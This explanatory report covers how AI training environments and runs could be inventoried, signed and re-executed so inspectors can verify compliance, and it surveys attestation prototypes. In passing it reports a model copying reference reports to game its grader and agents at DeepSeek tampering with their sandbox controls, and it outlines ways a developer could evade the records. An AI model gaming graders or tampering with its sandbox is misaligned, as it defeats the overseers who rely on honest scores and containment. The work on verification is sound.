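Radia, an invented company, is training an assistant to help hospitals read X-rays. Its reinforcement-learning run, Run 12, uses 2,000 environments. The run starts from an existing checkpoint, updates the weights 1,000 times and saves a new checkpoint after every 50 updates. An inspector will later want to know whether the run complied with a tool-only rule.

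### One entry for each environment

Radia writes an entry like this for every environment, with the digests shortened here:

```json
{
  "entry": 1204,
  "name": "compare-earlier-scans",
  "description": "Model finds a patient's earlier scans in a test archive and drafts a report. Up to 10 turns.",
  "use": "training",
  "image": "sha256:5b0c71fe…",
  "tasks": "sha256:e2914a07…",
  "grader": "sha256:77d8c3b1…",
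  "tools": "sha256:0fa6e95d…",
  "network": "sha256:c41b2288…",
  "salt": "8d2f60aa…"
}
```

The description is for the inspector to read, and the five digests identify the exact files behind it:

| Digest | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Image | The sandbox's operating system and installed software |
| Tasks | The scans, patient histories and instructions |
| Grader | The grading code, the reference reports, and the weights and instructions of any model that grades |
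| Tools | The harness, the tools the model may call, and the limits on turns and time |
| Network | The list of services that the sandbox may reach |

A digest of the container image alone would miss much of this. In Du and colleagues' system, the sandbox mounts the software that runs the agent and the software that grades it as read-only files, separate from the task image. A process that the agent can't modify controls network access. Someone could therefore replace the grader or open up the network without changing the image's digest.

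Separate digests also save the inspector work. If 1,900 of Radia's environments use the same harness and limits, they all have the same tools digest, and the inspector needs to read those files only once.

The "use" field separates training environments from those that Radia uses only for evaluation. The salt is a random value that prevents anyone who has only the entry's digest from guessing its contents. For a live service such as web search, the tools file gives only the service's name, and Radia saves the replies with the rollouts. The rules would also need to fix the order and spacing of the fields, because an extra space changes an entry's digest.

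### Logging the list before training starts

Radia's software hashes the 2,000 entries and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree is even only if the number of entries is a power of two, such as 1,024 or 2,048. For other lengths, Radia can use the rule in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates. The rule splits a list at the largest power of two below its length, so the first 1,024 entries go on one side of the tree and the remaining 976 on the other. The software then splits each side the same way until every entry is alone.

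Before the first update, Radia sends a signed record to a transparency log that another organization runs. The record contains the run's identifier, the root of the tree, the number of entries and the digest of the starting checkpoint. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) similarly proposes recording dataset hashes in an append-only log before training begins, so that nobody can rewrite the record afterwards.

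To prove that entry 1,204 is on the list, Radia gives the inspector the entry and the digests needed to recompute the root. There are 11 levels between this entry and the root, and each level requires one digest of 32 bytes:

11 × 32 = 352 bytes

The last 16 entries are closer to the root, so they need only nine digests each. If the inspector wants to confirm the number of entries without seeing their contents, Radia can supply the digests of all 2,000 entries, which total 64 kilobytes. The inspector can then recompute the root from them.

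The logged record proves what Radia claimed and when, but not that training hadn't already begun. Radia could secretly train a model for a month, then log a harmless list of environments and use that model as the starting checkpoint. The inspector can at least use the checkpoint's digest to identify which model's earlier history to ask about.

### Describing the run as an SLSA build

Training turns inputs into output files, much as a software build does, so most of SLSA's provenance fields have a reasonable counterpart in Run 12:

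| SLSA field | Content for Run 12 |
|---|---|
| Subject | The final checkpoint |
| Build type | A published template for reinforcement-learning runs |
| External parameters | The training settings and the root of the environment list |
| Resolved dependencies | The 2,000 environment entries, the starting checkpoint and the training software, each with its digest |
| Builder identity | The computing cluster, including the people who operate it |
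| Invocation ID | "Run 12" |
| By-products | Digests of the rollout logs and intermediate checkpoints |

The subject needs a single digest, but a large checkpoint consists of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a signed manifest that lists the hash of every file. A root hash computed from the manifest can then identify the whole model in other documents, including SLSA attestations. The guide also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. Radia should therefore sign each checkpoint when saving it.

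*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a report on training open agent models, has good examples of settings that belong in the parameters. Each attempt ran in a sandbox with one processor core and about two gigabytes of memory. The agent had 30 minutes and no limit on turns, and it earned no reward if it ran out of time. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would care about all of these settings except perhaps the memory.

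The report also identifies the versions of three code repositories at the start of the run, but it shortens each version's identifier to eight characters. An attacker could create a different version with the same eight characters after about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. An inventory should therefore contain full digests.

Radia puts the root of the environment list in the external parameters because SLSA requires those to be complete at Build level 3 and does not require a complete list of dependencies. SLSA normally keeps digests with the dependencies, but it allows a digest in the parameters when the customer sends a configuration directly to the platform, as Radia would with its list.

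Radia's training code could still download another environment at update 500, and under SLSA that environment would merely be a missing dependency. A regulator could prevent this through the build type, which points to a written specification of how the build works. The specification could require the cluster to refuse any environment not on the logged list. The regulator should also make SLSA's optional invocation ID and start and finish times compulsory.

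SLSA has a separate field for internal parameters, which the platform sets. Verifiers don't need to check these, because SLSA assumes they trust the platform. If Radia runs its own cluster, it could put a setting it would rather not have checked in that field and still follow the specification. The template should therefore require every training setting to be an external parameter.

For Run 12's provenance to convince a suspicious inspector, an outside organization would also have to operate at least the part of the cluster that writes it. *AIBoMGen* describes a similar separation, in which the training platform acts as a neutral observer and signs the record instead of the developer.

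### The closest published list of training claims

The closest existing list that we know of comes from Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. They propose six kinds of claim about how a developer trained a model. The developer would issue each claim as an in-toto attestation, sign it through Sigstore and tie it to the digest of the finished model. All six would be useful for Run 12, but each needs an addition:

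| Claim | What it covers | What to add for environments |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset identifiers, digests and sampling policies | The task set of each environment, and the tasks used for each update |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and code versions | The grader and harness of each environment |
| Dependencies and environment | Lockfiles, a container digest and library versions | The sandbox image and network policy of each environment |
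| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Limits on turns and time, and any bonuses or penalties in the reward |
| Computing context | Type of chip, drivers and toolchain | Where the sandboxes ran, including any outside provider |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and digests of the outputs | The root of the environment list and any later changes to it |

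In the third claim, Tan and colleagues use "environment" to mean the software installed on the training computers, not the tasks in which the model earns its reward. A company could therefore fill in all six claims correctly for a run with 2,000 reinforcement-learning environments without identifying a single grader. Tan and colleagues also suggest recording the hyperparameters as a hashed summary, but an inspector would need the readable values as well.

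Unlike an environment inventory, their proposal is meant for screening models from outside a company. The company would use the claims to decide whether to admit a model to its systems, and software would then allow, quarantine or block it. The main threats are outsiders who plant malicious files or forge provenance. Tan and colleagues' position paper has a plan for testing but no results yet, and they don't claim that the design protects fully against attackers who adapt to it.

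### The steps and their signatures

An SLSA statement describes Run 12 as a whole. For a record of what happened along the way, Radia can use in-toto. The 1,000 updates form 20 segments of 50, each ending with a saved checkpoint. Radia registers every environment once and repeats the other four steps in every segment:

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register an environment | The environment's files | Its entry | The team that built it and a second reviewer |
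| Commit the list | All the entries | The root of the list | The manager of the run |
| Generate rollouts | The list and the last checkpoint | The rollout log | The machines that run the model |
| Update the weights | The rollout log, the last checkpoint and the training software | New weights | The trainer |
| Save a checkpoint | The new weights | The checkpoint and its manifest | The storage system |

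The rollout log has a line for each rollout with the entry number, the task, the reward and the version of the weights. Radia signs only the root of a Merkle tree built from these lines. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep learning training, similarly commits the checkpoints from each epoch (a pass through the training data) to a ledger as one Merkle root and stores only the segments later drawn for checking. Radia could delete most of its rollouts in the same way, as long as the inspector chose which ones to keep after Radia had logged the root.

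A regulator would write and sign the in-toto layout, in which the definition of the rollout step in segment 7 might look like this:

```json
{
  "_name": "rollouts-07",
  "threshold": 1,
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "environment-list", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "commit-07"],
    ["MATCH", "checkpoint", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "save-06"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ],
  "expected_products": [
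    ["CREATE", "rollout-log"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ],
  "pubkeys": ["<key of the rollout machines>"]
}
```

The first rule requires the rollouts to use the environment list that Radia committed for segment 7. The second requires the model to start from the checkpoint saved at the end of segment 6. If Radia trained a different model between the segments and swapped it in, the digests in its records would not match unless it also falsified the records.

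The matching procedure that Torres-Arias and colleagues set out compares only the files that a record lists. A rollout record that omitted the environment list would therefore pass the first rule, so the inspector's software must also check that the list is there.

The rules also compare digests only at the boundaries between segments. Within a segment, the weights change 50 times, and one rollout may involve several versions of them, as happened with INTELLECT-3. Radia could use shorter segments but would then have to save and hash more checkpoints.

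Run 12 would produce 2,000 registration records and 80 records from the 20 segments, which is little work for software. An outsider should hold some of the signing keys, particularly those of the rollout machines and the trainer. Otherwise, Radia could invent a set of records whose digests all match.

### Changing an environment during the run

After update 350, an audit finds that the model has been reading the reference reports in environment 1,204 and copying them to earn a high score. Radia's engineers repair the grader. They then record the change as follows:

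1. They register the repaired environment as entry 2,001, with a note that it replaces entry 1,204 and why. The old entry stays on the list.
2. They commit the longer list and send its root to the transparency log before segment 8 starts.
3. The layout requires the rollouts in segment 8 to match the new list.
4. Each line of the rollout log gives the entry number, so the inspector can tell which version of the environment the model used.

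The inspector can see that only the grader digest changed among the five. Radia can also prove that it did not alter the original 2,000 entries. The old tree contains six complete blocks, with 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64 and 16 entries. Radia supplies one digest for each block and one for the new entry, for a total of seven digests, or 224 bytes. The inspector uses the first six to recompute the old root, then all seven to recompute the new one.

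Rollouts that began before the repair may still be running when segment 8 starts. Radia can either discard them or use them under their old entry number. Discarding them wastes some computing time but gives the inspector a simpler record. If the fault is too serious to wait for the end of a segment, Radia can end the segment early by saving an extra checkpoint, but the regulator would have to allow for this in the layout.

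In-toto handles changes by replacing the whole layout with a newer one. This works well for revoking a stolen key, because records signed with that key are then no longer accepted. It would be clumsy for repairing a grader, because the new layout would apply to the entire run, including the segments that correctly used the grader's old version. Committing the list again in each segment avoids this problem.

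### What a random sample would find

None of these records can prove that a description is true. Entry 1,204 could have valid digests even if its files contained a 200-turn software-repair task and no X-rays. Someone has to open the files and compare them with the description, and this might take too long for 2,000 environments.

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 descriptions are false and the inspector examines 300 entries at random. Each false entry has an 85% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 20 are outside it is roughly 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 4%. The exact calculation divides the number of samples that contain no false entries by the number of all possible samples:

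P(at least one found) = 1 − C(1980, 300) / C(2000, 300) ≈ 96%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. The result depends heavily on how many descriptions are false:

| False descriptions among 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 96% |

To have a 95% chance of finding one of just five false descriptions, the inspector would need to examine about 900 entries.

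The 96% figure assumes that the inspector recognizes every false description in the sample. If the inspector has only an even chance of recognizing each one, the chance of catching at least one falls to 79%. The sample must also be random, and the inspector must draw it after Radia has logged the list. If Radia knew in advance which 300 entries the inspector would open, it could make sure those were accurate.

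If the inspector samples all entries with equal probability, the sample could miss the environment that matters most. If one falsely described environment supplied 30% of the tasks in Run 12, a sample of 300 entries would have only a 15% chance of including it. The inspector could instead pick 300 tasks at random from the rollout logs and examine the environments they came from. This method would almost certainly find that environment, and it would have about a 95% chance of finding one that supplied just 1% of the tasks. However, it relies on Radia to keep honest rollout logs.

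A false description isn't proof of cheating. An honest company could easily make 20 mistakes in 2,000 descriptions, and the inspector would find three of them on average. Calling a 10-turn task a 12-turn task is probably a mistake, while describing a software-repair task as X-ray reading would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

If Radia trained on an environment and never listed it, an inspector cannot find it by sampling the list, even by examining all 2,000 entries.

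### What each check establishes

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) holds that each source of evidence about software, firmware and circuit boards made with AI agents should count only toward the properties it can establish. Listing a product's components in a bill of materials, for example, doesn't prove that the product meets a requirement. Koch also ties evidence to an exact version, so an inspector who had approved entry 1,204 would have to examine entry 2,001 separately.

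The table applies this principle to Run 12. It leaves out re-execution, which could provide stronger evidence of binding by repeating part of the training.

| Check | Accuracy | Binding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the signatures | Identifies who made each claim, not whether it is true | None, since Radia could sign a list from a different run | None |
| Hash an environment's archived files | Confirms that these are the files Radia listed | None | None |
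| Examine 300 random entries | 96% chance of finding a false description if there are 20 | None | None |
| Check an entry's 352-byte proof | None | Ties the entry to the list logged for Run 12 | None |
| Compare the list with the root logged before training | None | Ties the list to the run's identifier | Rules out later changes to the list, but not an omission from the start |
| Match digests between steps | None | Shows that the records agree, though Radia could have invented them all | Reveals a missing segment, but not training outside the recorded run |
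| Check provenance from an independent builder | Confirms which files the builder loaded, but not their descriptions | Good evidence, if the inspector trusts the builder and has read the training code | Covers this run if the builder blocks unlisted environments, but not training on other computers |

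## Prototypes that record and sign AI training

A suspicious inspector would trust Run 12's records only if Radia didn't control the system that wrote them. Researchers have built several small systems for other kinds of AI training that try to keep the records out of the developer's control. In some, a platform operated by somebody else writes the records. Others rely on a processor that can prove what code it is running.

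### AIBoMGen: a platform that runs the job

Wiebe Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University built the prototype in *AIBoMGen*. An engineer sends the platform a dataset, a model to start from and some settings, and the platform does the rest:

1. A scheduler gives the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files.
2. The worker trains the model inside a locked-down container.
3. When training ends, the worker hashes the inputs, the trained model, the logs and the performance measurements. It puts the digests in an in-toto link and signs it.
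4. The worker writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format that refers to the link, signs that too, and uploads everything to storage that users can't write to.

The record covers much of the list of training claims from Tan and colleagues, including the data, the settings and the container.

Signing adds very little time. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. The jobs were tiny, so these figures are weak evidence about a run on thousands of processors.

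The time stays flat partly because the worker hashes everything once, at the end. This is safe if nothing can alter the files during training. But in reinforcement learning, a developer may repair a grader halfway through, and a digest taken at the end would identify only the repaired version. The platform would have to hash each environment every time it loaded it.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorized changes to files. They acknowledge that a harmful dataset in a valid format would pass unnoticed, because the platform checks the data's structure and not its quality or purpose. A falsely described environment would pass unnoticed too.

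### The price of a trustworthy observer

Users of AIBoMGen can't run their own code. The platform supports only classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers), using tables or images and Google's TensorFlow. The operators have to vet and add any new framework or script. The researchers considered monitoring engineers' existing tools instead, but that could have missed some steps.

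Reinforcement learning for coding agents could not run under these rules, because it consists largely of executing other people's code and code the model has just written. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a report on training a coding model, describes a typical arrangement. For each rollout, the system builds a container from the task's definition and tests its starting state, and then the agent works inside it. Before training, the developers put all 14,601 environment instances through this process and found 6.9% invalid, mostly because they failed the starting test. An operator vetting these environments would have to run unfamiliar code to find out which ones worked.

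The trainer is one program, so an outside operator could plausibly review it and each update to it. Reviewing the graders in 2,000 environments, and again after every repair, would be much slower. Nobody can review beforehand the commands that a model will write during the run.

AIBoMGen's ban is meant to protect the signing, so a platform for reinforcement learning could apply it only to the machines that train the model and write the record. Those machines would run only vetted code, and everything else would run in sandboxes elsewhere. The platform would hash the environments without approving them, much as AIBoMGen treats datasets. DeepSeek already separates its sandboxes from its training machines, so the layout is realistic. But the isolation would have to withstand tampering by the model as well as the developer, since agents at DeepSeek have tried to interfere with the software that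 controls their sandboxes.

The design also depends on who operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. A leading AI company would probably resist sending its weights and training methods to a government platform. Even if it agreed, a foreign inspector might not trust the agency.

### What a trusted execution environment proves

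A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let a company keep the job on its own machines while giving outsiders evidence of what ran there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host computer's operating system never holds, so the owner's ordinary software can't read or alter what happens inside.

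The evidence comes from a process called remote attestation. With Intel's TDX, the version in several of these prototypes, it works roughly as follows:

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software as it starts. This digest is called a measurement.
2. The software inside does its work and hands over some data of its own, such as the digests of a dataset and a checkpoint.
3. The processor combines the measurement and the data in a report, with a code that reveals tampering.
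4. A special Intel program checks the report and signs it with a key that other software can't reach. The signed result is called a quote.
5. If the job uses a suitable NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), the GPU supplies a similar report about itself, and the connection between the two chips is encrypted.

An inspector checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, then compares the measurement with that of a program they have already examined. If the two match, that program started inside a genuine TEE and reported those digests.

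The quote doesn't show that the program works as claimed, so someone the inspector trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces software with that measurement. The launch measurement may also miss programs that start later. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a component to the virtual machine's operating system to measure machine-learning programs while they run. Reinforcement learning would need something similar, because a run keeps loading environments.

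TEEs therefore change the trade-off in AIBoMGen but don't remove it. A developer can run any code, and the hardware identifies it, but the inspector learns little until someone reviews the code.

### When the suspect owns the chips

The inspector must trust the chip makers to have designed the protection correctly and kept their signing keys safe. This could also be a political problem under an international agreement, because a government may not want to rely on another country's chip companies.

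Physical access is a harder problem. Much of the commercial use of TEEs is in cloud computing, where a customer wants protection from the company that runs the servers. That company also has physical access to the chips, but it usually risks losing business if customers catch it cheating. Under a tool-only rule, the party under suspicion may own the chips, keep them in its own building for years, and have the money and motive to attack them.

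The prototypes largely leave this case aside. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) exclude attacks on the physical hardware, such as tapping the connection to memory, and leave defenses against side channels to other work. A side channel is an indirect leak, for example through the time a calculation takes, and they note that such leaks are common and can expose keys. The signing keys matter most here, because a company with a stolen one could produce a valid quote for a training program that never ran, and the quote would pass every check the inspector made. A TEE in a sealed or supervised machine would provide much better evidence than one its owner could open at leisure.

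By 2026, TEEs for AI were ordinary commercial products, though far from universal. Microsoft and Google both rent them out, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). It reports that encrypting traffic between processor and GPU causes a slowdown of under 7% when running a model with 8 billion parameters, and near zero for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs in the same system. However, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that most widely available TEEs are still on central processors, and that full-scale training entirely inside one is often impractical. For companies with older or mixed hardware, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes training at full speed on ordinary chips while recording cryptographic commitments, then repeating selected parts inside a TEE.

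### Atlas: a record for every stage

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted execution environments to record a model's history from data preparation to deployment. A small program runs alongside each stage and hashes everything that goes in or comes out. When the stage ends, the program signs the hashes together with evidence from Intel TDX about the computer, and sends the record to a modified version of Sigstore's log, Rekor. Each record also contains a hash of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back through its checkpoints to its data. The records use C2PA, a standard that news organizations and photographers adopted early to show where images came from.

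The threat model is unusually relevant to a tool-only rule because it includes dishonest producers, who might leave dependencies out of their declarations to get around regulations and may collude with the company running the computers. The chips and the people who run the log and check the records are trusted, and physical attacks and side channels are again out of scope.

Spoczynski and colleagues, who all work for Intel, argue that Atlas would expose undeclared dependencies because it captures everything that enters the pipeline. That is plausible for files the pipeline loads while Atlas is running. But they support the claim with a security analysis, not an experiment in which someone tries to hide a dataset. Atlas also could not record a second pipeline that a company ran without it.

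Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests that fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models, BERT and a BGE model that ranks search results. The Atlas paper also identifies a gap in the prototype, which protects data moving between the processor and the GPU but produces no evidence about the GPU itself, where most of a large training run takes place.

### PAL*M: hashing data in random order

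PAL*M extends the evidence to the GPU, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It also fixes a weakness that Chantasantitam and colleagues identify in Atlas, which hashes whole files. Training software often leaves a large dataset on disk and reads records from it in random order. Someone who controls the disk could supply the genuine file when Atlas hashes it, then supply altered records during training.

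PAL*M instead hashes each record when it arrives inside the TEE and multiplies the result into a running total:

total = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … (mod q)

Here h is a function that turns a record and its position in the dataset into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q, so the product never exceeds 2,048 bits. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so an honest shuffle doesn't change the product. Secretly swapping two records does change it, because h depends on each record's position.

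This would suit reinforcement learning, in which the trainer draws tasks at random from many environments. The total depends on which tasks appear and how often, so it would differ between two runs that used the same environments in different proportions. A list of digests can't distinguish such runs. An inspector couldn't read the proportions from the total, but could check the developer's task log by recomputing the total from it.

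Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 425 minutes, of which hashing took about 24. When the dataset fitted in protected memory and needed hashing only once, the extra time fell to a few seconds. For fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the overhead was at most 2.3%. These figures don't include the time added by the TEE itself, because the comparison runs used one too. All the tests used a single GPU, and the researchers leave proofs for training across many machines to future work.

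### Sentry: checking files on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses tampering by outsiders after a creator has signed a model or dataset, whether on a sharing platform, in transit or on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the creator and the user are both honest. Their software checks the signature as the files load into GPU memory.

Ordinary signing tools hash files on the CPU, which can take up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry splits the file into blocks that the GPU hashes in parallel, and was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. With small batches, Sentry's checks took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset. The ordinary method's checks took 41% for the image dataset and 76% for the text dataset.

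For datasets, Sentry keeps a separate running total for each source, even when the sources are shuffled together. An environment inventory could use the same method to keep one total per environment. Sentry's checks are fast enough that it would also be practical to verify a grading model's weights every time the training system loaded them.

However, Sentry doesn't attest to the training itself, so a company could train on an unlisted environment by loading it without Sentry. Sentry assumes an honest user, but Gan and Ghodsi suggest that GPU-based trusted execution environments (TEEs) could relax that assumption.

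### Laminator: proving a property without showing the files

Atlas and AIBoMGen sign digests of files, so an inspector still has to see the files to know what is in them. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of PAL*M, removes this need by running a short Python program, called a measurer, inside a TEE. The measurer reads the confidential data and signs a statement about it, such as the ratio of men to women in a dataset. A trusted certifier reviews the measurer beforehand and specifies which statements it may sign.

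An inspector could use this to answer questions about environments that a company considers trade secrets. For example, a certified measurer could read the settings of all 2,000 environments in Run 12 and sign the statement "no task allows more than 10 turns", so Radia would not have to hand over any tasks. The measurer would be much less useful for questions that need judgment, such as whether a task really trains a model to read X-rays.

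Laminator runs only on central processors. Its overhead for training was at most 0.32%, but the training was already very slow. A film-review classifier with about 2 million parameters took nearly two and a half days to train. Duddu and colleagues also caution that attestation confirms which computation took place but not that it was correct, so a certified measurer with a bug would sign wrong answers.

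### TAIBOM: withdrawing a signature

The other prototypes mostly address whether a record was accurate when it was signed. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, also addresses what should happen if a component later turns out to be bad. Their format links signed descriptions of datasets, training code, settings and weights. If a dataset is found to be poisoned, an investigator can follow the links to every model trained on it. The same links could identify every model trained in an environment with a broken grader. They leave the procedure for withdrawing the affected signatures to future work.

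TAIBOM organizes signed claims and provides a toolkit for making them, but it doesn't include an independent observer. Safronov and colleagues state that "trusted" in its name doesn't mean secure, and that the guarantees depend on honest dataset providers and signers. They report no measurements of overhead. Signing datasets of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) remains a practical problem. They suggest hashing samples instead, but this could easily miss one added environment.

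### How the prototypes compare

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), also in the table, describes a system that needs no special hardware. At every update, the system adds a fingerprint of the weights and a digest of the training data to a signed chain, so a verifier can later test selected updates. In the practical version, an obfuscated program does the signing, and the design assumes that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate that program. This assumption would be much harder to rely on if the developer had months to study the program.

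| Prototype | Who observes the training | Root of trust | Workloads tested | Overhead | Reinforcement-learning environments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | A separate platform | The platform's operator and signing key | Small classification and regression jobs | 0.35–0.39 seconds per job | No |
| Atlas | Software beside the training job | Intel TDX and the log's operator | Fine-tuning BERT and a BGE ranking model | Under 8%, preliminary | No |
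| PAL*M | Software inside a TEE | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Training GPT-2, fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters | Up to 5.6%, on top of the TEE | No |
| Laminator | A certified program inside a TEE | Intel SGX and the certifiers | Small classifiers | Up to 0.32%, on top of the TEE | No |
| Sentry | Nobody; it checks files as they load | Honest creators and users | Image and text models and datasets | 5–13% of data-loading time with small batches | No |
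| TAIBOM | Nobody; the parties sign their own claims | The signers | None reported | Not measured | No |
| Training Witnesses | A program on the developer's machines | An obfuscated signing program, plus later checks | Language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | No |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because each group used a different baseline, but they suggest that the overhead of hashing and signing is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an environment inventory.

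### Records from reinforcement learning itself

Some reinforcement-learning researchers already keep detailed records of their own runs. In *FSPO* (2026), the training software records the state of the source code, a digest of the configuration and a log of actions and their outcomes. *Train What You Deploy* fixes its lists of training and evaluation tasks in a manifest, so that others can check whether the two overlap. Either record would be a useful start on an inventory, but the developers produced both records themselves.

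Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes a system that comes closer to a tamper-evident record. It logs every step an agent takes and links the entries with hashes, so changing one breaks the chain. It then repeats the recorded actions in the same version of the environment to check whether the results match. Liu tested it on only two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, with very small neural networks. Liu also states that such a check can't establish that the recorder was honest.

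Some prototypes have an independent observer and others record reinforcement learning, but none does both. Combining the two seems feasible, but it would take more than running the trainer inside a TEE.

Suppose Radia does that for Run 12. The software in the TEE hashes each environment, rejects any that isn't on the logged list, and signs the final checkpoint. There are so many sandboxes that Radia runs them on ordinary machines outside the TEE. Radia could then send the listed X-ray environment to be hashed, run a software-repair environment in the sandboxes, and return those rollouts and rewards to the trainer. The list, the quote and the checkpoint's digest would all be genuine, but the model would have learned from a different environment. An inspector who read the saved rollouts might notice, unless Radia had disguised them.

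To close this gap, the sandboxes would need attestation too, but none of these prototypes attempts anything on the scale of DeepSeek's platform. A simpler option would be to put only the graders inside the TEE and send them the model's finished work. Radia could then no longer swap the grader, although it could still change the task or the tools. This would be easy for X-ray reports, which are short texts. It would be harder for software repair, because the grader has to run tests on the whole project that the model has edited. The developers in *Train What You Deploy* already keep the tests out of the sandbox until the agent has finished, so that the model can't cheat. Their grader is therefore already separate and could be moved into the TEE.

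## Checking a signed record against the computation

An inspector who doubts Run 12's records could repeat part of the training and see whether it produces the checkpoint that Radia signed. Baker and colleagues place this method in the first half of their framework, which covers computing that a developer has declared. The verifier checks that the developer produced its models and outputs as declared, then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second half covers undeclared computing.

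Baker and colleagues want evidence that the record of a declared training run is *faithful* and *unique*. A record is faithful if running the declared program on the declared data gives the declared result. It is unique if, in practice, nobody could have produced a faithful record without doing the training. Repeating parts of the run tests faithfulness. Uniqueness requires extra safeguards, and one of the best doesn't suit reinforcement learning.

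### Repeating one segment

The inspector could check one of Run 12's 20 segments, each of 50 updates, like this:

1. Radia saves the full training state at every checkpoint and logs its digest, along with digests of the data used in each segment.
2. The inspector then draws a segment at random, say segment 8. In *SciCheck*, the draw depends on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to its records, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.
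3. Radia hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the training code for segment 8, and the inspector compares their digests with the log.
4. The inspector runs the 50 updates on machines that Radia doesn't control.
5. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that Radia logged for the end of the segment. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the two relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, and compares the result with a tolerance.

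Besides the weights, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. If any of these were missing, an honest run might not repeat correctly.

The length of a segment greatly affects how much computing a check needs. Suppose Radia used an unlisted environment in two of the 20 segments. Repeating three segments chosen at random would take 15% of the original computing and have only a 28% chance of including at least one of those two. If Radia saved its state after every update, the inspector could instead repeat 30 single updates chosen at random from the 1,000. This would take 3% of the original computing and have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 100 affected updates.

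The drawback is storage. A common optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, so a saved state holds three numbers per weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, at four bytes per number, each saved state would take up 1.2 terabytes, and a thousand would take up 1.2 petabytes. Drawing the sample in stages, as *SciCheck* does, would let Radia delete most of the saved states.

Xia and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 100-update run that fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters. They planted three faults: a false report of the model's loss (its error on the training data), a false report of the size of an update, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten updates at random, accepted the first seven it checked and caught the false update size on the eighth. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It took that long partly because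 the auditor had to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint for each update it checked.

Another approach is to concentrate the checks on updates with unusual reported values. On a smaller model, this cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests that targeted a raised learning rate, but increased it by 38% in a test that targeted skipped updates. The number of updates to check was chosen using knowledge of the planted faults, which an inspector wouldn't have.

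### From proving ownership to checking treaties

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training data and checkpoints and letting a verifier choose which stretches of training to check. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) developed a similar method for proving ownership of a model, on the reasoning that only its creator would have the full training record. Its verifier reran the stretches of training in which the weights changed most and allowed for small differences from the recorded results.

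In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit adapted the method to checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier would repeat only selected segments. Researchers have since found ways to make false records that pass some of these checks, and the newer safeguards are mostly heuristics with limited testing.

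Repeating declared work is now a familiar proposal for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds it in three of the eight sets of proposals it compares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes it among the checks at declared computing sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proofs of training as still needing research and development.

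### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

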